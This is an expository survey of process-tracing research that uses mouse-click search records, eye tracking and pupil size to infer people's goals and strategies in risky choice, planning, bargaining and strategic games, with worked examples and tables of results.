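Suppose a shopper opens the prices of phones 1, 2, 3 and 4, then the camera of phone 4, then the camera of phone 2. The three moves between prices and the one between cameras are attribute-wise, and the move from phone 4's price to its camera is option-wise. The index is (1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6, which would fit a shopper who shortlisted phones by price and then compared the cameras of two of them.

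However, the index also depends on the shape of the table. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that Böckenholt and Hynan criticised it for this reason in 1994 and proposed a replacement. With six phones and three attributes, each box shares its phone with two other boxes and its attribute with five. Someone clicking at random would score about (2 − 5) / (2 + 5) = −0.43. With two options and four attributes, they would score +0.5.

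Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, use the replacement, which corrects for the numbers of options (G) and attributes (R):

SM = √N × [(GR/N) × (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) − (R − G)] / √[G²(R − 1) + R²(G − 1)]

N is the total number of moves. The formula measures how far a record departs from random clicking, in standard deviations. For the shopper above, with G = 6, R = 3 and N = 5, the score is −1.6. Random clicking would produce a score that low roughly one time in ten, so these five moves are only weak evidence that the shopper was comparing phones attribute by attribute.

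Even a long record of what someone looked at does not establish which strategy they used to choose. A shopper with a good memory could read every phone's price, then every phone's camera specifications, and still give each phone an overall score. Inferring the strategy from an index of search order assumes that people think about facts in the order they look them up.

### A rule that predicted choices better than search

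In *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between two gambles. When neither gamble can lose money, a person using the rule first compares the minimum gains. If these differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain, the person takes the gamble with the higher minimum. Otherwise the person compares the probabilities of getting the minimum. If those differ by at least ten percentage points, the person takes the gamble with the lower probability. If not, the person takes the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

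For example, one gamble offers a 50% chance of €500 and another a 10% chance of €2,500, and both otherwise pay nothing. Both minimums are zero, so the person next compares the probabilities of winning nothing, which are 50% for the first and 90% for the second. The heuristic picks the first gamble, as did 36 of 41 students. Brandstätter and colleagues used this problem to help decide the order of the steps, so it is not an independent test. But across 260 other problems, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than three theories in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, and better than ten other rules of thumb.

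Whether people use the priority heuristic affects what we can infer about their goals from their choices. Prospect theory attributes many choices between gambles to people giving too much weight to small probabilities. Brandstätter and colleagues reply that this is only an interpretation of the choices, and that it assumes people multiply outcomes by some function of probability. Someone following the heuristic never does this multiplication.

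Because the heuristic specifies steps, researchers could check it against records of how people searched. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that people often moved between an outcome and its probability, as they would if weighing one by the other. By Pachur and colleagues' count, 11 of the paper's 28 tests went in the direction the heuristic predicted, 3 went the opposite way and 14 were not statistically significant.

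The researchers who ran the 2013 experiments included the heuristic's three originators. They argued that no model describes a process perfectly, so the fair test is whether a rival does better. In their first experiment, 40 students chose between pairs of gambles in Mouselab. The heuristic predicted 62.6% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for prospect theory. It also better predicted the direction of the students' search. Between 23% and 26% of their moves went from a fact about one gamble to the same fact about the other, which is closer to the 25–33% the heuristic predicts than to the 14% expected if people weigh outcomes.

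The rest of the data fit the heuristic less well. If students were using it, they should have opened more boxes on problems that needed more comparisons, but the average fell slightly, from 13.2 for one comparison to 11.9 for three. How often they opened each box matched neither theory well and depended more on how similar the gambles were. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that people look most often at what matters most to them.

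Much of the disagreement depends on what people do before they start comparing gambles. Pachur and colleagues assumed that everyone first reads every box once, one gamble at a time. This involves many moves between outcomes and probabilities, so they expected such moves to make up 42–50% of the total even for someone using the heuristic. Without that assumption, the frequent moves of this kind that Johnson and colleagues found would be much stronger evidence against the heuristic. When Pachur and colleagues tried a different reading order, both theories fit worse, and they kept the original.

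The records are still good reason to doubt that people follow the heuristic step by step, even on problems where it predicts their choices. People may also switch strategies. In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues found signs that students relied more on the heuristic when the gambles were close in expected value, and made more trade-offs when one was clearly better.

### Inferring planning strategies from clicks

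*Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* explains that the original Mouselab is unsuitable for studying planning because choosing one gamble does not affect the next. A version called Mouselab-MDP adds a sequence of decisions. In one task that Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) describe in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, the participant guides a spider through a web in three steps, along one of six paths. Each location hides a gain or loss of up to $48. Before setting off, the participant can pay $1 per location to reveal the amount hidden there. The participant's bonus is based on the total along the path minus these fees.

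The largest gains and losses tend to be at the ends of the paths. A participant who reveals only the nearest locations is planning short-sightedly, while one who starts at the ends is looking where the most money is at stake. Jain and colleagues show a participant who began by checking only the nearest locations and by the last round was checking only those at the ends. Two participants who planned in these different ways could still send the spider along the same path, so researchers would need their clicks to distinguish them.

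Jain and colleagues compiled a list of 79 strategies, which differ in what a person looks at first and when they stop looking. In one kind, the person stops after finding a path worth at least $48, much as a satisficer would. Their program works out which strategy most probably produced a participant's clicks. Suppose that someone who plans backwards from the end would open a final location first nine times in ten, and someone who plans one step ahead only once in ten. A first click on a final location then multiplies the odds of backward planning over one-step planning by nine. The program combines such evidence from all the clicks, and allows for slips and for strategies missing from the list.

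The researchers tested the method on simulated participants whose strategies they knew, and it recovered those strategies accurately. With real participants, they could check it only indirectly, by confirming that it detected the expected effects of feedback and task structure. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) later used the same task to study how people discover new strategies, and *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* uses it to give people feedback on how they decide.

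All of this assumes that each click corresponds to one step of planning, and that participants want the bonus. A participant who reveals nothing might be a poor planner, might think the information isn't worth $1, or might want to finish quickly. The researchers know what looking costs because they charge a fee for it, but they still have to assume how much the participant cares about that cost.

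### Did not want, or did not see

A participant who never opened a box cannot have rejected that option because of what was inside. An observer can therefore look for preferences among the options the person saw and draw no conclusions about the others. In the shopper example, an observer who saw from a record that the search ended at phone B would not conclude that the shopper preferred B to C.

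People can overlook an option because of their goals, as when someone skips a brand they already dislike, but also because of where it appears. Reutskaja and colleagues placed the snacks on the screen at random, yet students looked first and more often at certain parts of the display and chose more snacks from those parts. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment with provisional choices, about half the students searched from the top of the screen down, and these students did worse when the best sum was near the bottom.

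Not choosing an option is better evidence of not wanting it if the person saw it, though people can forget what they have seen. Students chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time when it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had looked at four other new snacks since.

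## What search records show about goals in bargaining and games

In a negotiation or a game, the result depends on what another person does, so a choice reflects what the decision maker wants, what they expect the other person to do and how far ahead they have thought. Someone who offers a business partner half the profits may care about fairness, may fear that the partner would reject a smaller share, or may not have noticed that the partner is in no position to refuse. Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to tell such explanations apart by using Mouselab boxes to hide the amounts at stake.

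### A bargaining game with three rounds

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. The first player proposed how to divide about $5.00, and the second player accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, the second player proposed how to divide about $2.50. After another rejection, the first player proposed how to divide about $1.25, and if the second player rejected that too, both got nothing.

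Suppose both players want as much money as possible and each knows this about the other. They can find the best opening offer by backward induction, which means working backward from the last round. In the third round, the second player would accept almost nothing, because refusing would leave them with nothing, so the first player would keep practically all of the $1.25. In the second round, the second player would therefore have to offer $1.25 and could keep the other $1.25. So in the first round, the first player has to offer $1.25 and can keep $3.75. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's plan is the best reply to the other's from every point in the game onwards. The equilibrium offer is the second sum minus the third, and the first sum does not affect it as long as it is large enough.

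Participants offered $2.11 on average, which is closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to $1.25. Fairness could explain such generous offers, but so could selfishness. A selfish player who looks only one round ahead would see that the second player could demand the whole $2.50 in the second round, and would offer $2.50 to prevent it. A selfish player who reasons all the way to the end may also offer more than $1.25, for fear that an opponent would reject $1.25 as an insult.

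### Which boxes people opened

Players could open the boxes containing the three sums as often as they liked. The sums varied a little from game to game, which gave people a reason to keep looking. *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) reports that 19% of participants never looked at the second sum and 10% never looked at the third. Anyone who skipped either sum could not have calculated the difference between the two. Participants spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum, 20–30% on the second and only 5–10% on the third. They mostly moved forward through the rounds, whereas someone using backward induction would start with the third sum. People who looked at the later sums more often, or moved backwards more often, had a weak tendency to make and accept offers nearer the equilibrium.

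The shares of time are weaker evidence than the unopened boxes. Crawford notes that in later experiments of this kind, people sometimes left a box open while they stared out of the window.

A person who always splits money equally needs to know only the first sum and has no reason to open the boxes containing the second and third. Leaving those boxes closed therefore fits a simple wish to be fair about as well as it fits a failure to think ahead. It does count against the more elaborate explanation that people reason perfectly but also care about fairness. Crawford points out that the equilibrium offer still depends on the later sums when players care about fairness, and someone who never opened those boxes cannot have worked out what a fair-minded opponent would do later in the game.

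### Offers to a robot

To separate fairness from short-sightedness, the researchers told some participants that they were bargaining with a computer that would play like a rational, self-interested person. If people made generous offers only out of concern for the other player, they should have offered the computer $1.25. In a working paper with the same title, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) report that participants offered it $1.84. After the researchers taught them backward induction, they offered it $1.22.

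The average offer to a person was 86 cents above the equilibrium. Replacing the person with a robot removed 27 cents of this, about 31%, and the training removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness caused some. Untrained players' offers to robots were still above equilibrium, which also counts against theories that explain generosity purely by a dislike of inequality or a wish to return kindness, since those theories predict equilibrium offers to robots.

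This division assumes that the robot removed only concerns about fairness, but Crawford points out that it also removed uncertainty about the opponent. A participant facing a person has to guess whether that person can do backward induction and whether they would turn down $1.25 out of annoyance. Some of the 27 cents may therefore reflect caution among people who wanted only money, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of fairness. It would understate that effect if some participants felt that money they kept from the robot came at the experimenters' expense.

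The training raises a similar doubt, because participants may have learned from it what answer the researchers expected as well as how to find it. The search records reduce this doubt, because trained participants opened the boxes in roughly the order that backward induction requires, although nobody had taught them how to search. Before the training, facing a robot had changed people's search only slightly, and they still looked mostly at the first sum even though there was no longer another person to be fair to. This small change is the experiment's best evidence that people had not looked ahead, and it depends on both the change of opponent and the search record.

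The researchers also paired trained participants with untrained ones. Johnson and colleagues report that offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium of $1.25 and $2.11. Training one player in a pair of people therefore removed only about half of the 86-cent gap. The rest could be fairness, or trained players may have learned not to risk offering $1.25 to an opponent who might reject it. How much of the generosity a researcher attributes to fairness depends partly on whether they first remove the human opponent or first teach backward induction.

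Playing against a machine seems to make people less generous without clearly removing their dislike of a bad deal. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants play a three-stage bargaining game against another person, an AI agent based on GPT, or an AI agent whose earnings might go to another participant. People offered more to other people than to the AI agent, but they were not significantly more willing to accept an unfair offer from a person than from the AI agent. They were more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant.

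### Two assumptions about search

Crawford names two assumptions that link decision rules to look-ups, in response to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's view that economists should test their theories only on choices. The first, Occurrence, is that if a person's decision rule uses a piece of hidden information, the person must have looked it up. The second, Adjacency, is that when a rule combines pieces of information in a basic calculation, the person looks them up one right after another.

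Occurrence is hard to dispute, although it can fail if people can guess what is in a box. The sums in the bargaining game varied only slightly, so someone who had opened every box in the first few games could have estimated the later sums without looking. Occurrence also rules out few decision rules, because people who open many boxes will usually open the ones a rule requires, whether or not they are using it.

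Adjacency excludes much more but is easier to doubt. Like the shopper with a good memory, a person could memorise all the numbers before working out what to do, and we would then learn nothing from the order of their look-ups. Crawford raises this possibility but replies that opening a box takes almost no effort, whereas keeping numbers in mind is harder. Suppose someone needs to add two hidden numbers and multiply the total by a third. If they open the first two boxes, add the numbers and then open the third box, they never have to remember more than two numbers at once. If they multiply each number separately and add the results, they have to remember three at one point. People who want to remember less will therefore open the first two boxes one right after the other.

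Researchers can test both assumptions on people whose decision rule they know. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, taught a group of participants to find equilibria and paid them for doing so, but did not teach them how to search. These participants looked up everything the equilibrium rule required in 98% of cases, including every case in which they got the answer wrong. Occurrence therefore could not show whether a participant had found the equilibrium. Adjacency was a better indicator, since it held in 94% of cases in which participants found the equilibrium and 47% of cases in which they did not.

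The test has two limits. Only 15 of the 32 recruits passed the exam after the training, so the group was unusually able. Training can also affect how people search, so someone who worked out the same rule alone might open the boxes in a different order.

### Eighteen games and two identical rules

Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied these assumptions to 18 games in which two players choose at the same time and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The researchers hid every payoff in its own box. Participants played each game against a new partner and did not learn the results until the end, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

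The researchers wanted to know how people predict what a partner will do. Level-k rules are one family of answers. A level-1 (L1) player assumes that the partner chooses at random and therefore picks the decision with the highest average payoff. An L2 player expects an L1 partner and picks the best reply, an L3 player expects an L2 partner, and so on. Players at every level want as much money as possible and differ only in what they believe about their partner.

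In one of the games, the payoffs in points were as follows.

| Your decision | If your partner plays left | If your partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | You 75, partner 51 | You 42, partner 27 |
| Bottom | You 48, partner 80 | You 89, partner 68 |

An L1 player plays bottom because it averages 68.5 points, compared with 58.5 for top. An optimist also plays bottom, for a chance at the largest payoff, 89. A pessimist plays bottom to avoid the risk of getting 42, and an altruist plays it to seek the largest total for both players. An L2 player expects an L1 partner to play left, and so plays top. Top is also the equilibrium choice, because left is better for the partner whether the player chooses top or bottom.

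Someone who plays bottom could therefore have any of four goals. If they never opened the partner's boxes, Occurrence rules out the altruist. Choices in the other games can also distinguish the altruist and the pessimist from the rest, but L1 players and optimists make the same choice in all 18 games, so only search can separate them. An L1 player has to open all four of their own payoffs and compare them in pairs, by row or by column. An optimist can open them in any order and stop after seeing 75, 42 and 89.

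Among the 45 participants who played with hidden payoffs and no training, the choices of 11 fitted the L1 and optimist rules equally well, and better than any other rule. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues took search into account, they classified ten of the 11 as L1 players and one as an optimist. Search records therefore separated players whom choices alone could not, but these classifications may be less reliable than they seem. The researchers noticed that their display seemed to encourage people to move from left to right. An optimist who read the boxes along each row would have made the comparisons expected of an L1 player.

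How common each rule appeared to be depended on how much weight the researchers gave to search. One analysis used only choices. A second gave a choice less weight as evidence for a rule when the person had not made the look-ups that rule required. A third required each rule to explain both choices and search. In the table, players following the D1 rule exclude any decision that would be worse for the partner whatever happened, then treat the partner's remaining decisions as equally likely.

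| Rule | Choices only | Choices, discounted for poor search | Choices and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 24% (together with optimist) | 23% | 45% |
| Optimist | (included above) | 0% | 2% |
| L2 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| D1 | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| All others | 9% | 14% | 9% |

In the third analysis, the share of L1 players nearly doubled and the D1 players disappeared. Besides the 11 people whose choices had fitted two rules, another 16 were reclassified, ten of them as L1 players. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis rests on stronger assumptions about search, which they could not test, and that its results changed somewhat with how finely they graded people's searches. They therefore estimate that L1 and L2 players together made up 65–90% of participants. The finding that most people used one of these two simple rules seems safer than the exact split between them.

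To check whether having to look up the payoffs changed how people played, Costa-Gomes and colleagues had another 27 people play with all the payoffs visible. Their choices differed significantly from the main group's in only one game, and only for one of the two player roles, which is no more than chance would produce. But the groups were so small that the test could have missed a modest effect. The 27 people chose the equilibrium slightly more often than the main group in most kinds of game, and the researchers doubted that this was entirely chance.

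### Sixteen games in which choices were often enough

Two of the same researchers then designed games in which a choice would reveal much more. *Studying Cognition via Information Search in Two-Person Guessing Game Experiments* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2007) describes 16 games in which each player guesses a number. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and the computer moves any guess outside the limits to the nearest limit. A player earns more the closer their guess is to the product of their own target and their partner's guess.

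Suppose both players have limits of 300 and 900, your target is 1.3 and your partner's is 0.7. An L1 player in your position expects the partner to guess 600 on average, and so guesses 1.3 × 600 = 780. An L2 player in your position expects an L1 partner to guess 0.7 × 600 = 420, and so guesses 1.3 × 420 = 546. In equilibrium, you guess 1.3 × 300 = 390 and your partner guesses 300, because 0.7 × 390 = 273 is below the lower limit.

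Each game allowed between 200 and 800 possible guesses, so people were unlikely to match a rule's exact number repeatedly by accident. Of 88 participants, 43 made the exact guess that a single rule implied in at least seven of the 16 games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could therefore identify these participants' rules without search records. Twenty followed L1, 12 followed L2, three followed L3 and eight followed the equilibrium.

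They also concluded that the 35 L1, L2 and L3 players departed from equilibrium because of their beliefs about other people rather than altruism, spite, risk aversion or confusion. This inference about goals uses choices alone, and it is persuasive because the rules are based on the assumption that players want only money. Someone who wanted to help or hurt their partner would have had no particular reason to guess 546. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner could still have produced the guesses, but the design rules out the explanations economists would normally worry about.

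The search records often agreed with the guesses. One participant, who made exact L2 guesses in 13 games, began the first game by looking up their own lower and upper limits, then the partner's target and two limits, and finally their own target. An L2 player can do the calculation in this order. They average their own limits to predict the partner's guess, check that the guess falls within the partner's limits, and multiply it by their own target.

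Another participant, number 309, made the exact L2 guess in all 16 games. In the first game, this person looked up only their own limits and the two targets, not the partner's limits, which could have changed the partner's guess. In each of the next four games, they missed at least one of the partner's limits. Crawford explains that their guesses in those games matched L2 only because the missing numbers happened not to matter. After the fifth game, the participant began looking up nearly everything that L2 requires, a change that could not be detected from the guesses alone.

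Search records also misled the researchers at least once. Participant 415 made exact L1 guesses in nine games, but in nine of the 16 games never opened the partner's two limits one after the other, as Adjacency requires. They usually opened one limit, then their own target, then the other limit. Crawford explains this by suggesting that they were comfortable keeping three numbers in mind. The formal analysis classified them as a D1 player, so a memory only slightly better than the researchers had assumed was enough to make the analysis assign them the wrong rule.

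The guessing games also provided a broader test of Adjacency. Costa-Gomes and Crawford taught separate groups of people to use particular rules and recorded how they searched. Untrained people whose guesses matched L1 or L2 searched much like those who had been taught the same rule, which makes it less likely that training itself produced the expected search. But people did not always use the rule they had been taught. Of 19 people who learned D1 and passed a test on it, seven switched to L2 guesses when they played and lost money as a result.

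The eight apparent equilibrium players are harder to explain. They made exact equilibrium guesses 86% of the time when both targets were above one or both were below one, but only 22% of the time when one target was above one and the other below, as in the example. People who had been taught to find equilibria did about equally well in both kinds of game. The eight must therefore have been following some other rule that gives the equilibrium guesses in only half of the games. That rule could not be identified from their answers to a questionnaire afterwards.

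### Other tests that use only choices

Researchers have also studied short-sightedness in bargaining without recording search. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, describes an experiment in which Ken Binmore and colleagues compared bargaining games with one and two stages. Someone who reasons backwards should treat the second stage of a two-stage game exactly like a one-stage game with the same stakes. Yet people made less aggressive offers in the second stage. A concern for fairness that depends only on how much money each player gets cannot explain the difference, because the amounts were the same. The comparison shows that backward induction failed, but not what people were attending to.

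In other settings, researchers can largely take the goal for granted, whereas in the bargaining experiment it was itself in question. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) analyses more than 40 years of a contest on the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players take turns and the best strategy follows from backward induction. Many contestants played as though they only had to beat the next contestant. People on a game show presumably want to win, so these mistakes are better evidence about their foresight than about their goals.

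### Looking at a payoff and failing to use it

In *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) later used search records to examine whether people who choose badly have missed the relevant information or seen it and failed to use it. They studied a betting game with three equally likely states, A, B and C. The first player learns only whether the state is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. The players bet if both agree to, and otherwise both receive a fixed sum.

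In one version, the fixed sum is 10 and the second player would get 0 from a bet in state A, so a second player who knows that the state is A will refuse to bet. A first player who knows only that the state is A or B should realise that a bet could then take place only in state B, where they would get less than 10, so they should refuse too. A second player who knows that the state is not A still has to look up their own payoff in state A to predict what the first player will do, even though they know they cannot receive it. Hardly anyone would have a reason to open that box without thinking about the game from the first player's position, so opening it is unusually good evidence of strategic reasoning.

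People made the equilibrium choice about half the time in the simpler situations and a quarter of the time in the more complex ones. They were two to five times as likely to make it if they had looked at all the payoffs they needed. Brocas and colleagues used participants' look-ups and choices to sort them into four groups, three of which roughly matched L1, L2 and L3 players. They attributed the mistakes of 67% of participants mainly to incomplete attention. Another 21% tended to look at what they needed but still choose wrongly.

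A bad bet is weak evidence about a person's goals if they never opened the box that showed it was bad, just as not choosing a phone is weak evidence about a shopper's goals if they never saw it. If they did open the box, they may enjoy betting, or they may have reasoned badly.

Incomplete search is not always a mistake. The 12% of participants who usually looked at everything and chose the equilibrium earned less than the two middle groups, who looked and chose less strategically in complex situations. In those situations, the 12% overestimated how well their opponents would reason. The middle groups may have sensed that further reasoning would not earn them more against opponents who rarely did it, but Brocas and colleagues tentatively concluded that these groups were lucky.

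## Eye movements and pupil size

An eye tracker records where the eyes were pointing, whereas a Mouselab log shows only how long a box stayed open. It also works without boxes, so people can search an ordinary page with everything in view. Researchers have used eye trackers to look for signs of generosity and deceit. But some of them think that looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it. If so, a long look may be a cause of the choice rather than a sign of what the person wanted.

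### What an eye tracker records

As Wang explains in *Pupil Dilation and Eye-tracking*, researchers have to calibrate an eye tracker before it can convert eye positions into places on the screen. They do this by having participants look at a few known points. Researchers then draw an area around each piece of information, such as a price, and record how often, in what order and for how long participants look at these areas.

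The eye tracker's camera also measures pupil size. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) expresses it as a percentage of each person's own average, because the raw measurement depends on the camera's position. Pupils widen with mental effort, stress, arousal and pain, and they also respond to changes in brightness. A wide pupil may therefore mean someone is thinking hard or feels uncomfortable, but it does not show what they are thinking about.

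Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, use the term "correspondence assumption" for the usual idea that people process whatever they look at and nothing else. The assumption fails when someone stares at one number while thinking about another, or reads a number from the corner of their eye.

Franco-Watkins and Johnson asked 78 students to choose between 40 pairs of gambles. Each gamble had two outcomes and two probabilities, so each pair involved eight numbers. One group saw all eight numbers at once. For a second group, a mask covered each number until the student looked at it. A third group removed the masks with a mouse.

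| | All numbers visible | Opened by looking | Opened by mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks per choice | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Average length of a look | 0.27 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Share of the numbers looked at | 91% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Share of looks that were returns | 49% | 31% | 38% |

Students who could see all the numbers looked directly at slightly fewer of them. They may have read the rest with peripheral vision, or they may not have needed them, since the two probabilities in a gamble add up to 100% and one can be calculated from the other. Not looking directly at a number is therefore weaker evidence that someone didn't know it than not opening the box that hid it.

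Franco-Watkins and Johnson suggest using pupil size to judge how hard people are thinking about what they look at. But pupils widened steadily during each decision when masks hid the numbers, and changed much less when all the numbers were visible. The extra widening may have come from the effort of remembering hidden numbers rather than from weighing the gambles.

### Comparing eyes with mouse clicks

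Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with an eye tracker in a 1996 experiment in which people chose among apartments and between gambles. Ten measures, including people's final choices, differed significantly between the two methods. Opening boxes in Mouselab took longer than looking, and people searched more systematically when they had to open boxes. Using Mouselab may therefore cause some of the orderly comparisons that appear in its logs.

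Franco-Watkins and Johnson found milder differences. The mouse slowed people down, but all three groups moved between the numbers in nearly the same order, mostly between an outcome and its probability. Their choices did not differ significantly overall. In one type of problem, though, students who opened the masks by looking took the riskier gamble 59% of the time, compared with 39% for those who used the mouse. The researchers had not expected this and did not try to explain it.

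The size of the task may explain why the two experiments disagree. With only eight numbers to read, nearly everyone reads them all, so a slower method can do little to change what they learn. Franco-Watkins and Johnson also ran an earlier experiment with three options and four attributes, in which people using their eyes made more than twice as many looks as in the gambling task, while people using the mouse made about the same number in both. People seem less willing to go back and check with a mouse when there is more to check. Small samples may also have hidden some differences, because a comparison between two groups of 26 will miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

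### Looking at what other people would get

People who care about others' payoffs have a reason to look at them. Fiedler, Glöckner and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Social value orientation and information search in social dilemmas*, with one experiment on dividing money and one on contributing to a shared fund. Social value orientation measures how people weigh their own payoffs against someone else's, and is usually estimated from how they divide money. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, people looked at others' payoffs more the further they were from pure selfishness. The summary measures this distance as an "absolute deviation", which ignores direction, so someone who wants the other person to get less also counts as far from purely selfish. A look at another person's payoff may therefore show that it matters to the decision maker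 without showing whether they want it to be high or low.

In *Decision Processes in Prosocial vs. Proself Individuals*, Maeda and Hashimoto (2026) tracked the eyes of 123 students as they made six unpaid choices about dividing money. From those choices, they classified 82 students as prosocial and 41 as proself, meaning mainly concerned with their own payoff. On average, the prosocial students looked at the other person's payoffs 0.65 standard deviations longer than the proself students did. If looking times follow a bell curve, a randomly picked prosocial student would look longer than a randomly picked proself student about two times in three.

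But the prosocial students also looked longer at their own payoffs, by 0.45 standard deviations. Much of the difference therefore came from their looking longer at everything. The researchers also classified the students using the same six choices during which they recorded gaze. This means the experiment shows that gaze is correlated with generous choices, but not that it is correlated with a generous goal measured separately.

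In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff (2025) had 88 people play 192 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but whatever one player does, the other earns more by defecting. A player who wants only money should therefore defect regardless of what they expect from their partner. Participants cooperated in 23% of rounds.

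The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to the partner's payoff. This weight correlated 0.41 with the share of time spent looking at the partner's payoffs, so gaze accounted for about 17% of the variation. Gaze predicted what people did better than it predicted this weight. A program trained on the gaze and payoffs of all but one participant predicted how often the remaining participant would cooperate, and its predictions correlated 0.78 with the actual rates. Everyone played the same games, so differences in payoffs cannot explain why the predictions differed between people. But the program used each person's last look before choosing, and people tend to look at what they are about to choose. Some of its accuracy may have come from detecting decisions that people had already made.

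People can also use their gaze to make an impression. Fischbacher, Hausfeld and Renerte (2022), in *Strategic incentives undermine gaze as a signal of prosocial motives*, showed untrained observers a recording or live display of where another person was looking. The observers could judge from gaze alone how prosocial the person was, but only when the person had nothing to gain by being chosen for a later interaction. Otherwise, both selfish and prosocial people tried to appear prosocial.

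### Recovering what a deceptive sender knew

Wang and colleagues used gaze to work out what someone knew when their goal was already clear. A sender learned a secret number S, from 1 to 5, and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked a number A. The receiver did best by matching S, while the sender did best if the receiver picked S + b, where b was 0, 1 or 2. Apart from small random adjustments, their earnings in points were:

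Receiver: 110 − 20 × |S − A|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20 × |S + b − A|^1.4

Suppose S and b are both 2. If the receiver picks 2, the receiver earns 110 points and the sender about 57. If the receiver picks 4, those earnings are reversed. The sender therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver a reason to be suspicious. Receivers' picks had a correlation of about 0.3 with the secret number when b was 2, although standard theory predicts that messages should contain no information in that case.

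The researchers analysed the eye movements of ten senders over 45 rounds. The senders spent an average of 3.8 seconds looking at the payoffs for the true number, compared with 0.7 seconds for each of the other numbers. The researchers then predicted the secret number from the message and from the rows of payoffs the sender had looked at longest. They fitted the prediction on about two-thirds of the rounds and tested it on the rest.

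| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers who picked the wrong number | 58.5% | 77.9% |
| Wrong predictions from message and gaze | 28.9% | 37.9% |
| Receivers' average earnings | 87.5 points | 80.9 points |
| Earnings if they had followed the predictions | 101.7 points | 98.0 points |

The researchers knew the secret number, so this is a direct test of the assumption that senders look most at the row for the truth. It is less clear how widely the assumption holds. The same ten senders played both the rounds used to fit the prediction and the rounds used to test it. The screen also did not show b, so senders had to work it out from the payoffs, which gave them an extra reason to study the true row. In a version that displayed b and kept the same pairs together, the predictions would have given receivers 44% and 24% of the possible improvement in earnings, compared with about 60% in the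 main version.

Pupil size was not used in these predictions, but it increased with the size of the lie. When b was 1 or 2, the sender's pupils were about 2% larger just after the decision for each additional point between the message and the truth. This could reflect guilt or the effort of working out how much to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues favour effort as the main explanation, partly because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, whereas guilt about costing the receiver money should have led them to tell smaller ones. When b was 2, these senders' messages were 0.88 away from the truth on average, compared with 0.71 for the other senders.

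In this game, people who looked more at someone else's payoffs were more deceptive, whereas in the money-dividing experiments such people were more generous. A lie works better if the liar understands what the other person wants. An observer who took looking at others' payoffs as a sign of concern would have mistaken the more deceptive senders for the considerate ones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that senders who knew about the predictions could have looked at the row that matched their lie. Some signals may be harder to fake. Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldluecke (2018) cite evidence that people can hardly keep their eyes from showing that they recognise a face. They also report that many people, including professional interrogators, wrongly associate lying with evasive eye movements, so a liar may seem honest by holding a steady gaze.

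Tracking may also have made senders more honest. Wang and colleagues found no discernible effect, but when b was 2, the correlation between message and secret number was 0.41 for tracked senders and 0.23 for untracked senders. With so few senders, they could easily have missed a real difference.

### How looking could change a choice

The reasoning so far has assumed that people look at what matters to them. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, where people look also influences their decisions. In the basic drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. In the attentional version, how fast the evidence builds up depends on where the person is looking, as Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson (2014) explain in *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations*.

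Let v_A and v_B be the values of two options, and let E be the evidence for A over B. Over a short time Δt, the evidence changes as follows:

While looking at A: ΔE = d(v_A − θv_B)Δt + noise

While looking at B: ΔE = d(θv_A − v_B)Δt + noise

The parameter d sets the overall speed, and θ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the value of the unattended option counts. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference. The person chooses A if E reaches an upper boundary and B if it reaches a lower one.

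Suppose a shopper values snack A at 4 and snack B at 5. Let θ be 0.3 and d be 1 per second, with boundaries at +3 and −3 and no noise. While the shopper looks at A, the evidence rises by 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 per second. While the shopper looks at B, it changes by 0.3 × 4 − 5 = −3.8 per second.

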